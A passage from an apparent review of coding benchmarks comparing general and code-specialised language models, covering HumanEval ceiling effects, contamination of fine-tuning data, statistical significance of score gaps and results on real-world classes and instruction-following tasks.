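Jain and colleagues also compared HumanEval+ scores with scores on easy LiveCodeBench contest problems published since September 2023. The correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Base models and commercial models mostly did about equally well on both, but many fine-tuned open models did far worse on the contest problems. The instruction-tuned DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the contest problems. Its 6.7-billion-parameter version and CodeQwen,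 another code-specialised model, beat Claude 3 Sonnet on HumanEval+ but trailed it by more than 20 points on the contest problems.

Here the small specialists clearly fell further than the commercial general models. But their training on code is unlikely to be the main reason, because specialised base models showed no such gap. Jain and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data for open models was less varied. Some of that data also resembles the benchmarks. For example, evol-instruct, the collection that Matton and colleagues tested, includes the request "Calculate the perimeter of a square", and one MBPP problem is to write a function that does this.

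Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B, both instruction-tuned, appear in three of these retests:

| Benchmark | Llama 3 70B (general) | DeepSeek-Coder 33B (code-specialised) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 81.7% | 79.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| HumanEval Pro | 60.4% | 56.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, since September 2023 | 28.3% | 23.6% |

The ranking of the two models reverses on HumanEval+ and then returns to the original order. None of the gaps is statistically significant by the unpaired method, so the retests support the original impression that the models are about equally good.

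A new problem may still be familiar to a model, since contest problems often reuse old ideas. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) warns that testing on problems from after the training cutoff may not be enough, so it uses newly generated, unusual programs and mutated versions of existing ones. Recent reasoning models did surprisingly well on these. This is a useful correction to the 2024 results, most of which come from models that answered without extended reasoning.

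### How close HumanEval is to its ceiling

General models had passed 90% by July 2024, when Meta listed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet above that mark. By December, Yu and colleagues also listed two code-specialised models above 90%, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. They give OpenAI's o1-mini 97.6% in their results table but 96.2% in their text, a difference of about two problems. GPT-5's scores in 2025 were similar, at around 95%.

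At this level, models differ by only a few problems. A model that solves 156 of the 164 problems scores 95.1%, and one that solves 159 scores 97.0%. That three-problem gap is less than one standard error by the unpaired method.

Even a paired comparison has almost no room left to show a significant difference between top models. With one attempt per problem, the better model must solve at least six problems that the other fails, even with no losses in the other direction. To be significantly better than a model that solves 156 problems, a rival would have to solve all of those and six of the remaining eight, for a score of 98.8%. If wrong tests made three of the eight unsolvable, no rival could do it. Even a perfect score would not be significantly better than o1-mini's 97.6%, which implies 160 problems solved, because the lead would be only four.

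Researchers still use HumanEval in 2026, mostly for smaller models and controlled experiments. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) includes it at pass@1 and pass@8. The evaluators had to remove unsupported characters from some models' programs, because otherwise correct code would have failed. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses HumanEval+ to measure the effect of different prompts. But *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, describes HumanEval+ and the sixth version of LiveCodeBench as "legacy anchors", useful only for comparison with earlier work.

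### Whether the order holds on other coding tasks

HumanEval tests short, standalone functions, while most software consists of parts that depend on each other. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) tested seven models on classes, which are groups of related functions and data. The models got 84–89% right on classes that researchers had written for an earlier benchmark, but only 25–34% on 400 classes from real open-source projects.

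Half of the real classes came from a collection that model developers often train on, and half from projects created after March 2025. The models did about equally well on both halves, so memorisation can't explain much of the gap between artificial and real classes. Real classes depend on other code in their projects, and many of the errors came from referring to something that didn't exist or using the wrong type of data.

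General models seem to have an advantage when a task includes detailed instructions. *C3-Bench* (2026) gives models 2,195 Python programs with a piece missing and instructions for filling it, such as using a particular algorithm or a set number of lines. Open code-specialised models match the leading commercial models, which are general, on the usual completion benchmarks but are much worse at following these instructions. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B filled 39.5% of the gaps with working code when told how to write it, but followed the instruction only 8.0% of the time.

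The commercial models are probably also larger and better tuned, so specialisation may not be the cause. The researchers used 200,000 examples of such instructions to train the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model they tested. It then followed them 48.2% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. A code-specialised model can evidently learn this skill with little extra training. Most of the open models in the comparison date from 2023 and 2024.

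*LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports no clear winner between general and specialised models at finding and describing security flaws. Three of five specialised models did marginally better overall than their general counterparts, but general models often did as well or better without fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1, a general model, beat the specialised DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on every task. R1 is newer and reasons at length before answering, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation either.

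*Cross-Task Benchmarking and Evaluation of General-Purpose and Code-Specific Large Language Models* claims that specialists have an advantage even outside programming, but its evidence is weak. It compares the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama with general models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024. It also reports the gaps between models without plus or minus signs, so a reader can't tell from the figures which model was ahead. The paper claims that Code Llama leads in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with its statement elsewhere that code models generally fail at mathematical reasoning.

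Among newer models, general ones often get the best results on coding tasks. The leaders in *TREAT* (2025), which covers a range of programming tasks, include GPT-5, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, although *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (2025) repeats the common view that general models may lack depth in coding. None of the three leads on every task. GPT-5 scored 98.4% on summarising code but 26.9% on reviewing it, a difference that can't be seen from its HumanEval score.
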